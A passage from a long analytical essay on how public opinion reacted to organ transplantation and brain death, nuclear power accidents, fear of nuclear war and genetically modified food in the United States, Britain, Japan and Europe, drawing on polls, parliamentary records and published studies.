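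The organizers of the 2025 conference tried to invite a wider range of people. About 300 came, many of them researchers who were not yet born in 1975, according to Michigan Public (2025). Michael Imperiale, a virologist, told the station that researchers should not be the only ones with a say. He also doubted that a meeting like the first could work again, because so many people can now alter genes cheaply. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) nevertheless describes the two conferences as treating the public in a similar way, with scientists as performers and everyone else as the audience.

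## Organ transplantation in the United States, Britain and Japan

Organ transplantation shows how people in the United States, Britain and Japan reacted to the same technology, since the methods were similar in all three countries. Surgeons needed consent from donors or relatives, so distrust could reduce the number of operations as well as show up in polls.

Much of the distrust concerned brain death, the permanent loss of brain function in someone whose heart still beats because a ventilator keeps them breathing. Brain-dead donors provide more kinds of organs, in better condition, than donors whose hearts have stopped, according to *A scoping review of the perceptions of death*. But relatives see a warm body with a pulse and have to take the doctors' word that the person is dead.

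### The first heart transplants and the surgeons' retreat

On 3 December 1967 in Cape Town, the surgeon Christiaan Barnard performed the first transplant of a heart from one person to another. He avoided the question of brain death. His team switched off the donor's ventilator and waited until her heart had shown no electrical activity for five minutes, according to *Reperfusion Strategies in Donation After Circulatory Death Heart Transplantation*. A medical examiner then pronounced her dead. In August 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School published a landmark report on defining death by the state of the brain.

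Newspapers portrayed Barnard's patient, Louis Washkansky, as an "average" family man with a big smile, according to work by the historian Ayesha Nathoo described in *The public you want, the public you get*. The British press later treated the parents of the first IVF baby similarly. Washkansky died on the eighteenth day, of pneumonia and rejection of the new heart, according to *Heart Transplant*. Barnard's second patient, Philip Blaiberg, lived for 19 months. *The first human heart transplant and further advances in cardiac transplantation* reports that most attempts elsewhere in the late 1960s and early 1970s failed early.

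American surgeons began transplanting hearts three days after Barnard, but most gave up the operation within a few years. They stopped because their patients kept dying, not because of public outcry. The drugs then used to prevent rejection also weakened the body's defenses against infection. In the 1980s a more selective drug, cyclosporine, made rejection easier to control, and many hospitals took up heart transplants again.

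### Why approval produced few donors

In December 1967, the month of the first heart transplants, seven in ten Americans told Gallup they were willing to donate their organs after death. A model law was published in 1968, and within 18 months legislatures in 41 states had passed laws that let people leave their organs for transplantation.

The legal scholar Jesse Dukeminier thought the poll might be unreliable because people are bad at predicting how they would act on something so remote and frightening. In *Supplying Organs for Transplantation* (1970), he argued that many willing people would never sign a donor card because doing so would force them to imagine their own deaths. Doctors were already complaining of a shortage of donor hearts in March 1969, according to Science News' *50 years ago, doctors lamented a dearth of organ donors* (2019).

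Later surveys support Dukeminier. The table shows how far approval, willingness and action can differ.

| Survey | Support donation | Willing to donate their own organs | Carried a card or had signed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1967 | – | 70% | – |
| United States, 1985 | – | 50% | 19% |
| United States, 1993 | 94% | – | 28% |
| United States, 2005 | 93% | – | 53% |
| United States, 2025 | 93% | – | 54% |
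| Britain, 1982 | – | 71% | 19% |
| Britain, about 2008 | 90% | – | 25% |

The 1985 figures come from a journal abstract reprinted in the blog post *Up to your ears in ponder* (2007). Willingness may appear to drop from 70% to 50% only because the surveys asked different questions. In the 1985 survey, slightly more people said they would donate a relative's organs (53%) than their own (50%). That fits Dukeminier's theory, although a three-point gap could be due to chance.

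American City & County's *U.S. Public Is Taking Action to Support Organ Donation* reports that the share of Americans who had given permission on a card or driving licence almost doubled between 1993 and 2005, while support for donation stayed the same. Convenience probably mattered more than a change in attitudes. In the *2025 National Survey of Organ Donation Attitudes and Practices* by HRSA, the US agency that oversees transplants, 89% of registered donors had signed up through a motor vehicle office.

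Despite this high support, some Americans still worry about donation. When HRSA asked people who were willing to register why they hadn't, 16% said they feared that doctors would not treat them in an emergency. HRSA also asks whether people agree with various worries about donation. On average, 77% rejected these worries in 2005 and 67% in 2025. Most of that fall came between 2012 and 2019, when the survey went from telephone only to mostly online. People may have become more worried, or they may admit to worries more readily online than to an interviewer.

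Wording also affects the level of support. HRSA's question offered only degrees of support and opposition. In *Public Attitudes Toward Organ Donation and the U.S. Transplantation System*, a 2025 survey by the American Society of Transplant Surgeons, 75% of people were positive when asked how they felt about donation and transplantation, but only 55% trusted the national system to manage transplants.

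The British figures show the same gap between approval and action. The 1982 row comes from a Gallup poll that a minister cited in Parliament, as recorded in Hansard (1982). For about 2008, the Select Committee on European Union's *Seventeenth Report* quotes the head of Britain's transplant service calling public support "seemingly" very high.

### How long Panorama's effect lasted in Britain

On 13 October 1980 the BBC's current-affairs programme *Panorama* asked whether transplant donors were really dead. It described several American patients who had survived after doctors thought they were dead. Time's *British show on brain death angers doctors, upsets public* reports that in one of these cases a surgeon was about to remove a man's kidneys when he noticed the man's Adam's apple moving. A London photographer told the magazine, "I immediately tore up my organ donor card."

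The British Medical Journal replied within days with an editorial, *An appalling Panorama* (1980), which pointed out that none of the cases came close to meeting the criteria that Britain's medical colleges had published in 1976. One patient had taken a drug overdose and another had received a muscle relaxant, both of which can make a living person look dead. Doctors had considered only one of the patients as a donor. The editorial accepted that experts could reasonably disagree about whether doctors should have to record the brain's electrical activity, which Britain did not require. It also predicted that relatives would refuse consent and kidney patients would die.

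According to Hansard, a minister later told Parliament that surgeons had performed 59 kidney transplants in the four weeks before the programme, 44 in the four weeks after it and 56 in the next four. The initial drop of 15, about a quarter, could be due to chance, which can produce a difference of up to about 20 with numbers this small. The table gives more informative figures for longer periods, combining monthly averages from Hansard (1981) with yearly totals from Hansard (1983).

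| Period | Kidney transplants per month, United Kingdom |
|---|---|
| 1979 | 66 |
| January to September 1980 | 80 |
| October to December 1980 | About 58 |
| January to September 1981 | 65 |
| October to December 1981 | About 77 |
| 1982 | 86 |

The minister gave a figure of 37 transplants a month for the last three months of 1980, but this cannot be right if the other figures are. The total for 1980 was 894, and nine months at 80 a month account for 720, which leaves 174, or 58 a month. The same calculation gives 77 a month for the end of 1981. Transplants had nearly returned to their earlier level about a year after the broadcast, and they passed it in 1982. This agrees fairly well with an estimate cited in *Media content analysis of the introduction of a “soft opt‐out” system* that referrals of potential donors took 15 months to recover.

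The Panorama programme probably caused much of the drop in transplants that followed it, but the size of the drop depends on the comparison. In England, transplants fell by 24% between the year before the broadcast and the year after (Hansard, 1982), but the year before had been unusually good. Across the United Kingdom, transplants in the year after were only about 4% below their 1979 level. Transplants in England had also fallen by 11% between 1978 and 1979, without any scandal (Hansard, 1982). Even so, the drop began as soon as the programme aired, and at least one hospital unit reported that relatives had started refusing consent for the first time in months.

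These figures don't measure public opinion directly, because transplants also fall if doctors become reluctant to approach grieving families. But in 1986, Lewis and Snell concluded in *Increasing kidney transplantation in Britain* that the battle for public sympathy had "largely been won".

The doctors were slow to respond publicly. According to NZPA's *Doctors’ boycott sinks ‘panorama’*, they boycotted a programme in November 1980 that would have let them reply, but agreed to another planned for February. In March 1983, the government told Parliament that the medical colleges had confirmed their criteria for diagnosing brain death (Hansard, 1983). The doctors who made the diagnosis could not belong to the transplant team, and they had to repeat the tests. This statement may have helped keep people's trust, but it came too late to explain the recovery.

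### Japan's long gap

Juro Wada performed Japan's first heart transplant at Sapporo Medical College in 1968. The recipient died, and critics questioned both whether the recipient had needed the operation and whether anyone had properly confirmed the donor's brain death, according to *Challenges in advanced heart failure care in Japan*. Wada was accused of murder but never convicted. *Cultural sensitivity in brain death determination* says that widely publicized claims that the case was handled corruptly left an apprehension about brain death that persists today.

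Japanese surgeons did not transplant another heart until after Parliament passed a law on brain death in 1997. They continued to transplant kidneys from living relatives and from donors whose hearts had stopped. Medical specialists published standards for diagnosing brain death in 1974, and the government approved donor cards in 1977 without defining death, according to *Public appraisal of government efforts and participation intent in medico-ethical policymaking*. A national debate began in the 1980s. Doctors, religious groups, politicians and the media took part, according to *A Brief History of Bioethics in Japan*.

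The 1997 law was a compromise. As *Conscience in health care and the definitions of death* explains, it treated brain death as death only for people who had agreed to donate and whose families did not object. Two patients in the same condition could be legally dead or alive depending on whether they had agreed to donate. Donors had to consent in writing and be at least 15. A revision that took effect in 2010 let families decide when the patient had left no instructions, and allowed children to donate.

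In 2000, only 5 of Japan's 76 deceased donors were brain-dead. In 2020, 68 of 77 were, according to *Japanese Perception of Organ Donation and Implications for New Medical Technologies*. The revision seems to have changed the kind of donor much more than the number, although 2020 is a poor year for comparison because the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted hospitals. Heart transplants became more common, reaching 115 in 2023, the first year with more than 100, according to Kotani (2025) in *Barriers and solutions for introducing donation after circulatory death (DCD) in Japan*. But 861 people were waiting for a heart in January 2024, and the average wait was over four years. Kotani attributes the long list partly to treatments, such as mechanical pumps, that keep patients alive while they wait.

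### Law, culture or scandal?

The law explains much of Japan's shortage of donors after 1997. In 1993, 94% of Americans supported donation but only 28% had given written permission. If American doctors had needed written permission from every donor, they would have lost nearly three-quarters of potential donors. So the small number of brain-dead donors in Japan under the 1997 law is weak evidence of distrust. The increase after 2010 also suggests that many families were willing to donate once the law allowed them to decide.

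But the law does not explain why Japan didn't pass one until 1997, or why its parliament made it so strict. A strict law can prevent willing people from donating, but changing the law may do little to persuade others. Since 2020, England has presumed that adults consent to donation unless they opt out. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* reports that an official working group found no reliable evidence that such laws raise consent rates on their own. Even under a permissive law, doctors still have to deal with relatives who may refuse.

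Japan has one of the world's highest rates of donation by living people, so its public clearly doesn't reject transplants as such. Many writers still blame Japan's delay on religion and culture, especially Confucian ideas about the family. Culture may well explain why Japanese law gives relatives so much power, but some Americans also have religious objections. HRSA found that two of the strongest predictors of opposition to donation among Americans were believing that a body should be buried whole and thinking that donation was against their religion.

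Denmark, which has no Confucian tradition, is also a problem for the cultural explanation. It was the last country in Europe to accept brain death in law, and public support for donation there was very low in the 1990s. *From motivation to acceptability* (Nordfalk, Olejaz and colleagues, 2016) reports that by 2016 Danish support was among the highest in Europe. Public opinion on donation can therefore change within a generation.

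The scandal explanation fits the contrast between Britain and Japan better, but Wada's case did not cause the whole gap. Surgeons in many countries abandoned heart transplants in the 1970s, and Japan became unusual only in the 1980s, when others resumed. Lack of punishment also can't be the whole explanation, since donations in Britain recovered without any doctor being punished.

A more important difference may be that British doctors could answer the accusation. The patients on Panorama were alive, their medical histories were known, and anyone could compare their cases with criteria published four years earlier. In Japan, the donor was dead and the profession had no agreed standard in 1968, so nobody could establish whether Wada had taken the heart from a living person. An acquittal could not have settled the question, since it would have shown only that prosecutors had failed to prove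 a crime.

British hospitals also kept performing transplants, including about 760 kidney transplants in the year after the Panorama programme, so people continued to meet patients whom the operation had helped. In Japan, distrust helped keep heart transplants from resuming for more than 30 years. With no new recipients to offset the memory of Wada's patient, there was little to reduce that distrust.

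Three countries are too few to show whether the missing criteria or the long interruption mattered more. A better test would be a country where a similar scandal broke before doctors had agreed on criteria, but surgeons kept operating. If trust recovered there within a year or two, the interruption would look like the main reason distrust lasted in Japan.

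## Nuclear power and nuclear war

British kidney transplants returned to their usual level about a year after the *Panorama* programme, but American support for nuclear power has taken decades to recover from reactor accidents. Fear of nuclear war has fallen and returned more than once, although no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Pollsters have asked about both nuclear subjects for decades, so the polls show how concern changes much better than those on IVF or gene splicing.

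### How three reactor accidents changed opinion

One series of polls has asked Americans whether they favour or oppose building more nuclear power plants. The table gives selected results from ABC News/Washington Post's *Opposition to Nuclear Power Spikes* (2011).

| Poll | Favour | Oppose | Recent accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1976 | 61% | 22% | – |
| Mid-April 1979 | 44% | 43% | Three Mile Island, late March |
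| May 1979 | 52% | 42% | – |
| November 1980 | 47% | 47% | – |
| April 1983 | 27% | 65% | – |
| 30 April 1986 | 28% | 68% | Chernobyl, four days earlier |
| 19 May 1986 | 19% | 78% | – |
| March 1990 | 22% | 76% | – |
| June 2001 | 42% | 52% | – |
| June 2005 | 34% | 64% | – |
| July 2008 | 44% | 53% | – |
| April 2011 | 33% | 64% | Fukushima, a month earlier |

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, faulty equipment and operators' mistakes partly destroyed a reactor core. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), people nearby received far less radiation from the accident than they get each year from natural and medical sources. But officials contradicted one another, and the governor advised pregnant women and small children to leave.

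Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviewed more than 40 polls taken in the months after the accident. Before the accident, supporters of new plants outnumbered opponents by 26 percentage points. Their lead fell to one point afterward, grew to 19 by August, and disappeared for a while after the official inquiry reported in October. In January 1980 it was 12 points, so supporters had regained 11 of the 25 points they had initially lost.

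The largest fall in the table came later, and no major accident preceded it. Support dropped by 20 points between November 1980 and April 1983. ABC News switched polling partners from Harris to The Washington Post between the two polls, which may account for some of the drop. Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* argues that an energy crisis made reactors seem necessary in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution, and that by 1982 people no longer saw a need for them. Bisconti Research also advises on how to promote nuclear energy. It goes too far in saying that support took three years to drop, but its explanation fits the decline after 1980.

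The Office of Technology Assessment puts more weight on smaller mishaps and on the rising cost of reactors. The nuclear industry had long said that emergency shutdown systems had a negligible chance of failing. In February 1983, one failed twice in four days at a plant in Salem, New Jersey. The polls can't show which of these causes mattered most.

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, reduced support for nuclear power by another nine points in under three weeks, a loss of about a third of its remaining supporters. The sociologist Eugene Rosa, in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, describes the American public as ambivalent after Three Mile Island and firmly opposed after Chernobyl, with almost no change up to March 1999. But support was 37% in April 2001 and 42% that June. Blackouts in California earlier that year may have reminded people why they might want more power stations.

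In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. That April, American support for new plants was 11 points lower than in 2008, but about the same as in 2005. The share who were strongly opposed had risen from 23% in 2008 to 47%. Nobody had asked the question for almost three years, so some of the change since 2008 may have come before the accident.

Gallup asks a milder question, whether people favour using nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that support peaked at 62% in 2010 and exceeded opposition through 2015, but in 2016 only 44% were in favour and 54% were opposed. Gallup attributes the low point mainly to cheap oil and gas. Fukushima is a less likely cause, since supporters still outnumbered opponents four years after it.

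Fukushima had a much greater effect on policy in Germany, where the government decided to give up nuclear power. But according to Rosa, Germany had been considering that step about a decade earlier. Japan was also already rethinking its nuclear plans after a 1999 accident at Tokaimura. Fukushima therefore strengthened doubts that both countries already had. In the United States, most reactors kept running even when 78% of the public opposed building new ones. In the polls after Three Mile Island, only 15% to 20% of Americans wanted to close every plant permanently.

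### Demand for stricter rules

Gallup also asked whether nuclear plants should cut back their operations until the government put stricter regulations in place. The share of Americans who said yes rose from 40% in 1976 to 66% after Three Mile Island, fell to 55% a year later, in 1980, and returned to 66% after Chernobyl. The 1980 drop could reflect fading alarm, but regulators had introduced new safety requirements by then, so the thermostatic model could explain it equally well.

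Many people's opposition depended on how safe they thought the plants would be. Resources for the Future compared 12 questions that linked new plants to safety and found that opposition varied by 40 points depending on how much reassurance the question contained. Between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary halt until experts had answered the safety questions, but only 21% to 26% would have objected to more licences if the government insisted on better standards. Many Americans would have accepted reactors on conditions, like the women who approved of IVF but wanted more tests first.

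In 1976, voters rejected all seven state proposals to restrict nuclear power. Voters approved one in Oregon in 1980 and another in Massachusetts in 1982. By 1984, ten states had laws setting conditions for licensing new reactors, such as a proven way to dispose of the waste.

As the research on dread would predict, years without another serious American accident did not persuade people that one was unlikely. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* describes a 1999 Associated Press poll in which 60% thought nuclear plants had become safer. But half still thought a serious accident was likely at an American plant, the same share as in 1989.

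### Why support for nuclear power recovered

In March 2025, 61% of Americans favoured using nuclear energy, one point below the 2010 record. A year later, a record 46% wanted the country to put more emphasis on it, up from 39% in 2021, according to Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026). But 53% would oppose a plant in their own area. That is down from 63% in 2001 and above the 45% recorded in 1976, before any of the three accidents, though the question was slightly different then.

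In the *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026), 77% of respondents favoured nuclear energy, compared with 61% when Gallup asked almost the same question the year before. Everyone in Bisconti's survey chose a side, while about 4% of Gallup's respondents had no opinion, but that difference is too small to explain the 16-point gap. Bisconti's use of an online panel may explain more of it. Both pollsters found support at or near a record high.

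Energy prices are the most common explanation for the recovery, but they don't explain the latest rise well. Bisconti found that 44% of people who call energy a very serious problem strongly favour nuclear power, compared with 20% of everyone else. High prices would also explain why many Americans still wanted reactors in 1979, and low prices would explain why fewer did in 2016. However, the share of Americans who worry a great deal about the cost and availability of energy fell from 47% in 2022 to 35% in 2025, while support for nuclear power in Gallup's polls rose from 55% in 2023 to 61%.

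Climate change probably accounts for part of the recovery in support for nuclear power, mostly among Democrats. The climate argument had little effect in March 1999, when one poll found 60% of Americans opposed to building more nuclear plants and another found 55% opposed to nuclear power even as a way to deal with the pollution that causes climate change. Today, people who like nuclear power often give clean air or the climate as a reason. But support in 2025 was higher among Republicans (74%) than Democrats (46%), and emissions are probably not Republicans' main concern, since only 22% of them wanted more emphasis on wind power in 2026.

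News that large technology companies want nuclear power for their AI data centres may have sustained the increase in support, but it can't have started it. Support had already begun to rise by early 2023, and the companies' best-known agreements date from 2024.

In Gallup's 2026 data, 50% of adults aged 18 to 34 would have accepted a local nuclear plant, compared with 39% of those aged 55 and over. If about 8% of the adult population is replaced every five years, as older people die and teenagers turn 18, and the newcomers are 11 points more favourable, national support would rise by only about 0.9 points (0.08 × 11) in that time. Gallup's measure of emphasis rose by seven points over five years, so most of the change must have come from people changing their minds. Among Republicans, Pew Research Center found the opposite age gap, with 61% of those under 30 wanting more nuclear power, compared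 with 75% of those aged 65 and over.

Familiarity with a reactor may make local people more accepting of nuclear power. In 2022, 78% of people living near a nuclear plant said they would accept another reactor there. Decades without an accident may have reassured them, but plants also provide jobs, and people who fear reactors may choose to live elsewhere. Americans as a whole felt less well informed about nuclear energy in 2026 than in 2025, yet they viewed it more favorably.

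The recovery probably has several causes. Pew Research Center found that support for expanding nuclear power has grown since 2020 by 15 points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans, so at least one of the causes likely affects both parties. One such cause may be the passage of time. By 2025, 14 years had passed since Fukushima, about as long as the effect of a flood lasted in Gallagher's county insurance records.

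### Fear of nuclear war before and after the test ban

During the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union tested hydrogen bombs in the open air, and wind carried radioactive fallout around the world. Schools held air-raid drills. In 1959, radioactive strontium-90 began to turn up in wheat and milk. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes an advertisement showing the famous pediatrician Benjamin Spock looking anxiously at a little girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried." The group behind it, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), campaigned for a ban on nuclear tests.

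The share of Americans who expected a world war within five years changed quickly. It reached 76% during the Korean War in the early 1950s, fell to 19% by August 1959, and rose to 53% in September 1961 during a crisis over Berlin. These figures come from Tom Smith's *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (2003), which draws on his 1988 review of polls about nuclear anxiety.

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Researchers interviewed people in two Illinois communities at the time and found that 65% had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout in the past week, compared with 28% that spring. Only about 4% had done anything for their own safety. By April 1963, 24% of Americans expected a world war within five years.

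In the summer of 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons everywhere except underground, and the US Senate approved the treaty in September. Public interest in nuclear weapons then collapsed, according to Boyer. The Student Peace Union, which had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions, disbanded after only 25 came in the spring of 1964. Boyer reports that the share of Americans who listed war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% in 1965.

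The real fall may have been smaller. Boyer cites both a book on Americans' hopes and fears and a collection of Gallup polls, so the two figures may come from different questions. Gallup's regular question about the country's main problem gave much lower figures even at the height of the alarm. Just after the missile crisis, 21% named the threat of war, the Cold War or atomic war, and another 31% named Cuba, according to Smith. Still, salience was clearly low by 1969, when Gallup let people list two or three problems and only 2% mentioned nuclear war, compared with 63% who mentioned Vietnam.

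In 1959, too, many more people considered war the most urgent problem than expected a war soon. People can reasonably give priority to a disaster they think is unlikely.

### The danger that remained

The arms race continued after the treaty. The United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after it than in the five years before. Engineers learned to fit as many as 16 warheads, each with its own target, on a single missile. A 1972 agreement limited the number of missile launchers but did little to limit the growing power and accuracy of the weapons they carried.

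The damage a war could do had therefore grown. But Boyer concedes that people may have had some reason to relax, because relations between the two countries had improved and war may have become less likely. If the chance of war had halved while the number of deaths expected from one doubled, the overall danger would have stayed the same. Nobody could measure the chance of war well enough to know whether the overall danger had risen or fallen.

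Years without nuclear war were weak evidence that the risk was low, much weaker than safe train journeys had been as evidence against railway sickness. If the chance of nuclear war had been 2% every year, there would still have been a 72% chance of getting through the 16 years from 1963 to 1979 without one (0.98^16). People living with that danger would probably have seen no war and might have concluded that they were safe.

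The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton thought that people had deadened their feelings because the prospect of annihilation was too painful to face. Boyer finds this plausible but incomplete, since a general habit of mind can't explain why Americans were alarmed in 1961, indifferent in 1970 and alarmed again in the early 1980s. He looks for causes that changed over time, such as the treaty, the Vietnam War and the government's argument that each side's weapons deterred the other from attacking. He thinks enthusiasm for nuclear power also reduced concern by giving people a hopeful image of the atom to set against the bomb.

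### Did the treaty reassure people, or did attention move?

The number of people expecting war was already low in April 1963, before the treaty, which suggests that the treaty did not cause the fall. The peaceful end of the missile crisis is a better explanation. Of the Illinois residents interviewed during and just after the crisis, 45% thought it had made war with the Soviet Union less likely, while 28% thought it had made war more likely.

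The treaty probably did reduce public attention to the nuclear danger. The editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* noticed the public losing interest by January 1964, more than a year before the United States greatly expanded the war in Vietnam. The treaty had also moved American and Soviet tests underground, which reduced the part of the danger that people met in daily life, such as fallout in their children's milk. The physicist Bernard Feld later called the agreement an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster."

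The Vietnam War then drew away many of the people who might have kept attention on the issue. At a SANE board meeting in July 1966, disarmament and nuclear testing came ninth on an agenda that was otherwise about Vietnam and related matters. Three years later the organization dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name. Attention did not return immediately when the war ended. In late 1975, months after the end of the war, the *Bulletin*'s next editor was still complaining of public apathy. He blamed arms negotiations for persuading people that the threat was shrinking.

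The test ban therefore seems to have started the decline by reassuring people, and Vietnam deepened it. This partly supports Orben's view that people stop worrying about one thing because they start worrying about another, but the test ban reassured people before they had found a new worry.

### Support for arms control when fear was low

Americans supported controlling nuclear weapons even when few expected war. In August 1959, only 19% expected a world war within five years, yet late that year 77% wanted to continue a temporary halt in nuclear testing. Boyer notes that opposition to testing weakened when tension with the Soviet Union rose and grew again when tension eased. Fear of a rival can make people want more weapons, as Wlezien's defence figures also suggest.

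Activism returned in the late 1970s. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* gives three reasons: radioactive contamination from power plants had revived nuclear fears, the end of the Vietnam War had freed peace groups for other work, and relations with the Soviet Union had worsened. By 1980, American groups were uniting behind a "freeze", under which both countries would stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons.

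The freeze was popular even among people who rarely thought about nuclear war. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies and found that 77% of Americans supported a freeze by both sides, with little difference by age, sex, income or education. In one Pittsburgh survey, people on average put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three. Most adults expected to die if war came, but they seldom worried about it, and most had never signed a petition or joined a group.

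Fiske says that this support had held firm since 1945. That is hard to check, because the freeze proposal was new and earlier polls must have asked about other agreements. The freeze was also easy to support because it would have bound the Soviet Union too, and most Americans rejected a freeze by the United States alone.

Public support put little pressure on politicians when few people were paying attention. In 1967 Jerome Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noticed that the public seemed hardly to care about missile-defence systems either way. In August 1969 the Senate narrowly approved a plan to build one. Americans had not necessarily come to like the arms race, but their inattention left the argument mostly to strategists and a few campaigners.

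After the Cold War, many people thought a nuclear attack was possible but did not worry much about it. In Pew Research Center's *Public Apathetic about Nuclear Terrorism*, from the 1990s, 72% of respondents saw a chance that terrorists would attack an American city with a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Only 13% worried about this a great deal, and 59% were not worried. Senator Richard Lugar had made the danger central to his unsuccessful campaign for president.

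Opposition to nuclear weapons remained common despite this lack of worry. In 2020, 66% of Americans said that no country should be allowed to have them, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Do Nukes Make the US Safer?* Fear returned after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The next month, *Nuclear fears in US amid Russia-Ukraine war* (Fox and Fingerhut, 2022) reported that close to half of Americans were very concerned that Russia would target the United States with nuclear weapons. The share who would support the United States dismantling its entire arsenal rose from 29% in 2016 to 39% in a later YouGov poll. As in the 1980s, far more people want every country to disarm than want the United States to disarm alone.

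## Genetically modified food and human cloning

Opposition to genetically modified (GM) food has lasted for decades without a disaster comparable to the reactor accidents that gave people a reason to turn against nuclear power. GM food comes from plants, animals or microbes whose genes scientists have altered. Opposition to human cloning has also lasted for decades, although nobody is known to have cloned a human.

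### How Europeans turned against GM food

The European Union has surveyed its citizens about biotechnology since 1991. According to CORDIS's *Europeans becoming more optimistic about biotechnology, survey finds*, optimism about the field as a whole fell steadily during the 1990s to a low of 41% in 1999, but by 2005 had returned to about its 1991 level.

Support for GM food did not recover. The table shows what share of people with an opinion agreed that GM food should be encouraged. The figures come from the European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010), and the last row is a simple average, not weighted by population.

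| | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 52% | 37% | 46% | 35% | 44% |
| Spain | 66% | 58% | 61% | 53% | 35% |
| Germany | 47% | 42% | 40% | 22% | 22% |
| France | 43% | 28% | 28% | 23% | 16% |
| Greece | 49% | 21% | 26% | 14% | 10% |
| Austria | 22% | 26% | 33% | 24% | 23% |
| Average of the 15 countries in the EU in 1996 | 50% | 39% | 42% | 32% | 28% |

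Support fell in 13 of the 15 countries between 1996 and 1999. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease", after assuring the public for years that beef was safe. American GM soybeans began arriving in Europe later that year.

Shops and governments reacted to the public mood. In 1996, two British supermarket chains began selling a cheap, clearly labelled GM tomato purée, which sold well. They withdrew it in 1999, when supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand foods. The EU approved no new GM crops from late 1998 until 2004.

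In 2003 the British public still seemed open to persuasion to Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2003), in *Climate change for biotechnology*, because opposition there had eased after 1999. British support did end up fairly high, but the average for the 15 countries fell by another 14 points between 2002 and 2010. Counting people without an opinion, 23% of EU citizens wanted to encourage GM food in 2010 and 61% did not. (The European Commission report's text says 27% and 57%, but its chart gives those as the figures for 2005.)

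Few Europeans had ever seen a GM crop. In 2009 farmers in the EU planted about 95,000 hectares, out of 134 million worldwide. Support tended to be highest in the countries that grew GM crops and lowest in those that had banned them. Living near the crops may reassure people, or governments may allow them where voters will tolerate them. Spain grew GM crops and its support still fell by almost half, which counts against the first explanation.

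### Fewer Europeans name it as a worry

Later surveys seem to show that the fear faded. The Genetic Literacy Project, a website that favours GM crops, reported that 66% of Europeans were concerned about GM ingredients in 2010 and 27% in 2019. ISAAA's *Europeans Now Less Skeptic About GMOs* (2020) describes a similar fall, from 63% in 2005. GMWatch, which campaigns against GM food, thinks anyone who believes Europeans have stopped worrying is deluded.

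GMWatch is right to distrust the comparison. GM ingredients ranked fourth among food worries in 2010, so at least three other worries must have scored 66% or more. But in *Europeans on today's food issues* (2019), a summary by the EU's food safety agency (EFSA), the top worry scored only 44%. The question had probably changed, though Europeans may instead have become much calmer about food in general. In EFSA's *Food safety* (2025), people could pick up to five worries from the topics they had heard of, and 25% picked GM ingredients.

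The ranking is more informative than the percentages. GM ingredients fell from fourth place in 2010 to eighth in 2019 and ninth in 2025. Microplastics, which first appeared in the 2019 survey, ranked fourth by 2025. Newer worries seem to have displaced an older one, as in Orben's cycle. When EFSA asked people to describe their food worries in their own words, only 6% mentioned genetic modification.

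These questions measure salience, so they can't show whether Europeans have come to accept GM food. Someone who would never buy it may still worry more about pesticides. People also have little reason to think about a product they rarely see. Scoop's *Research shows Euros more optimistic about biotech* noted the absence of GM products in Europe in the early 2000s. If strict rules kept GM food out of shops, they may also have led people to think about it less, as the thermostatic model would predict.

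### Americans ate it and still called it unsafe

In the United States, by contrast, GM food was widespread. By 2015 farmers were planting GM varieties on more than 90% of the country's maize and soybean land, and processed foods often contain maize or soy.

Pew Research Center's *Public and Scientists' Views on Science and Society* (2015) compared the views of 2,002 American adults with those of 3,748 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. It found that 37% of the public thought GM food was generally safe to eat and 57% thought it was unsafe, while 88% of the scientists thought it was safe. This 51-point gap was the largest on any of the 13 issues in the study, which included animal research and nuclear power.

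The association's members work in many fields, so the 88% figure includes people who don't specialize in GM crops. But specialists came to a similar view. NSF's *Science and Technology*, a review of polls by the US National Science Foundation, cites the National Academies' 2016 conclusion that there was no evidence of substantial harm from GM crops to health or the environment. In Pew's survey of the public, however, 67% said scientists did not clearly understand the health effects of GM crops.

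In a 2016 Pew survey, 39% of Americans said that GM food was less healthy than other food, 48% said it was equally healthy and 10% said it was healthier. The 39% isn't comparable with the earlier 57%, because the new question asked for a comparison and offered a middle answer. When Americans were asked the same question over several years, the share who called GM crops very or extremely dangerous to the environment rose from 21% in 2000 to 25% in 2010 and 43% in 2016, according to NSF. Growing worry about the environment in general probably explains only part of that rise, because concern about nuclear power stations grew by 10 points on a similar question between 2010 and 2016, compared with 18 for GM crops.

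Few of these people considered the issue important. In 2016, 6% of Americans said they cared a great deal about GM food and another 37% said they cared some.

Twenty years of eating GM food had therefore not made Americans comfortable with it. One reason may be that most didn't know when they were eating it, since national law did not require labels until 2022. People who unknowingly ate GM maize couldn't be reassured by the experience in the way that safe journeys reassured train passengers.

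### A looser law for gene-edited plants

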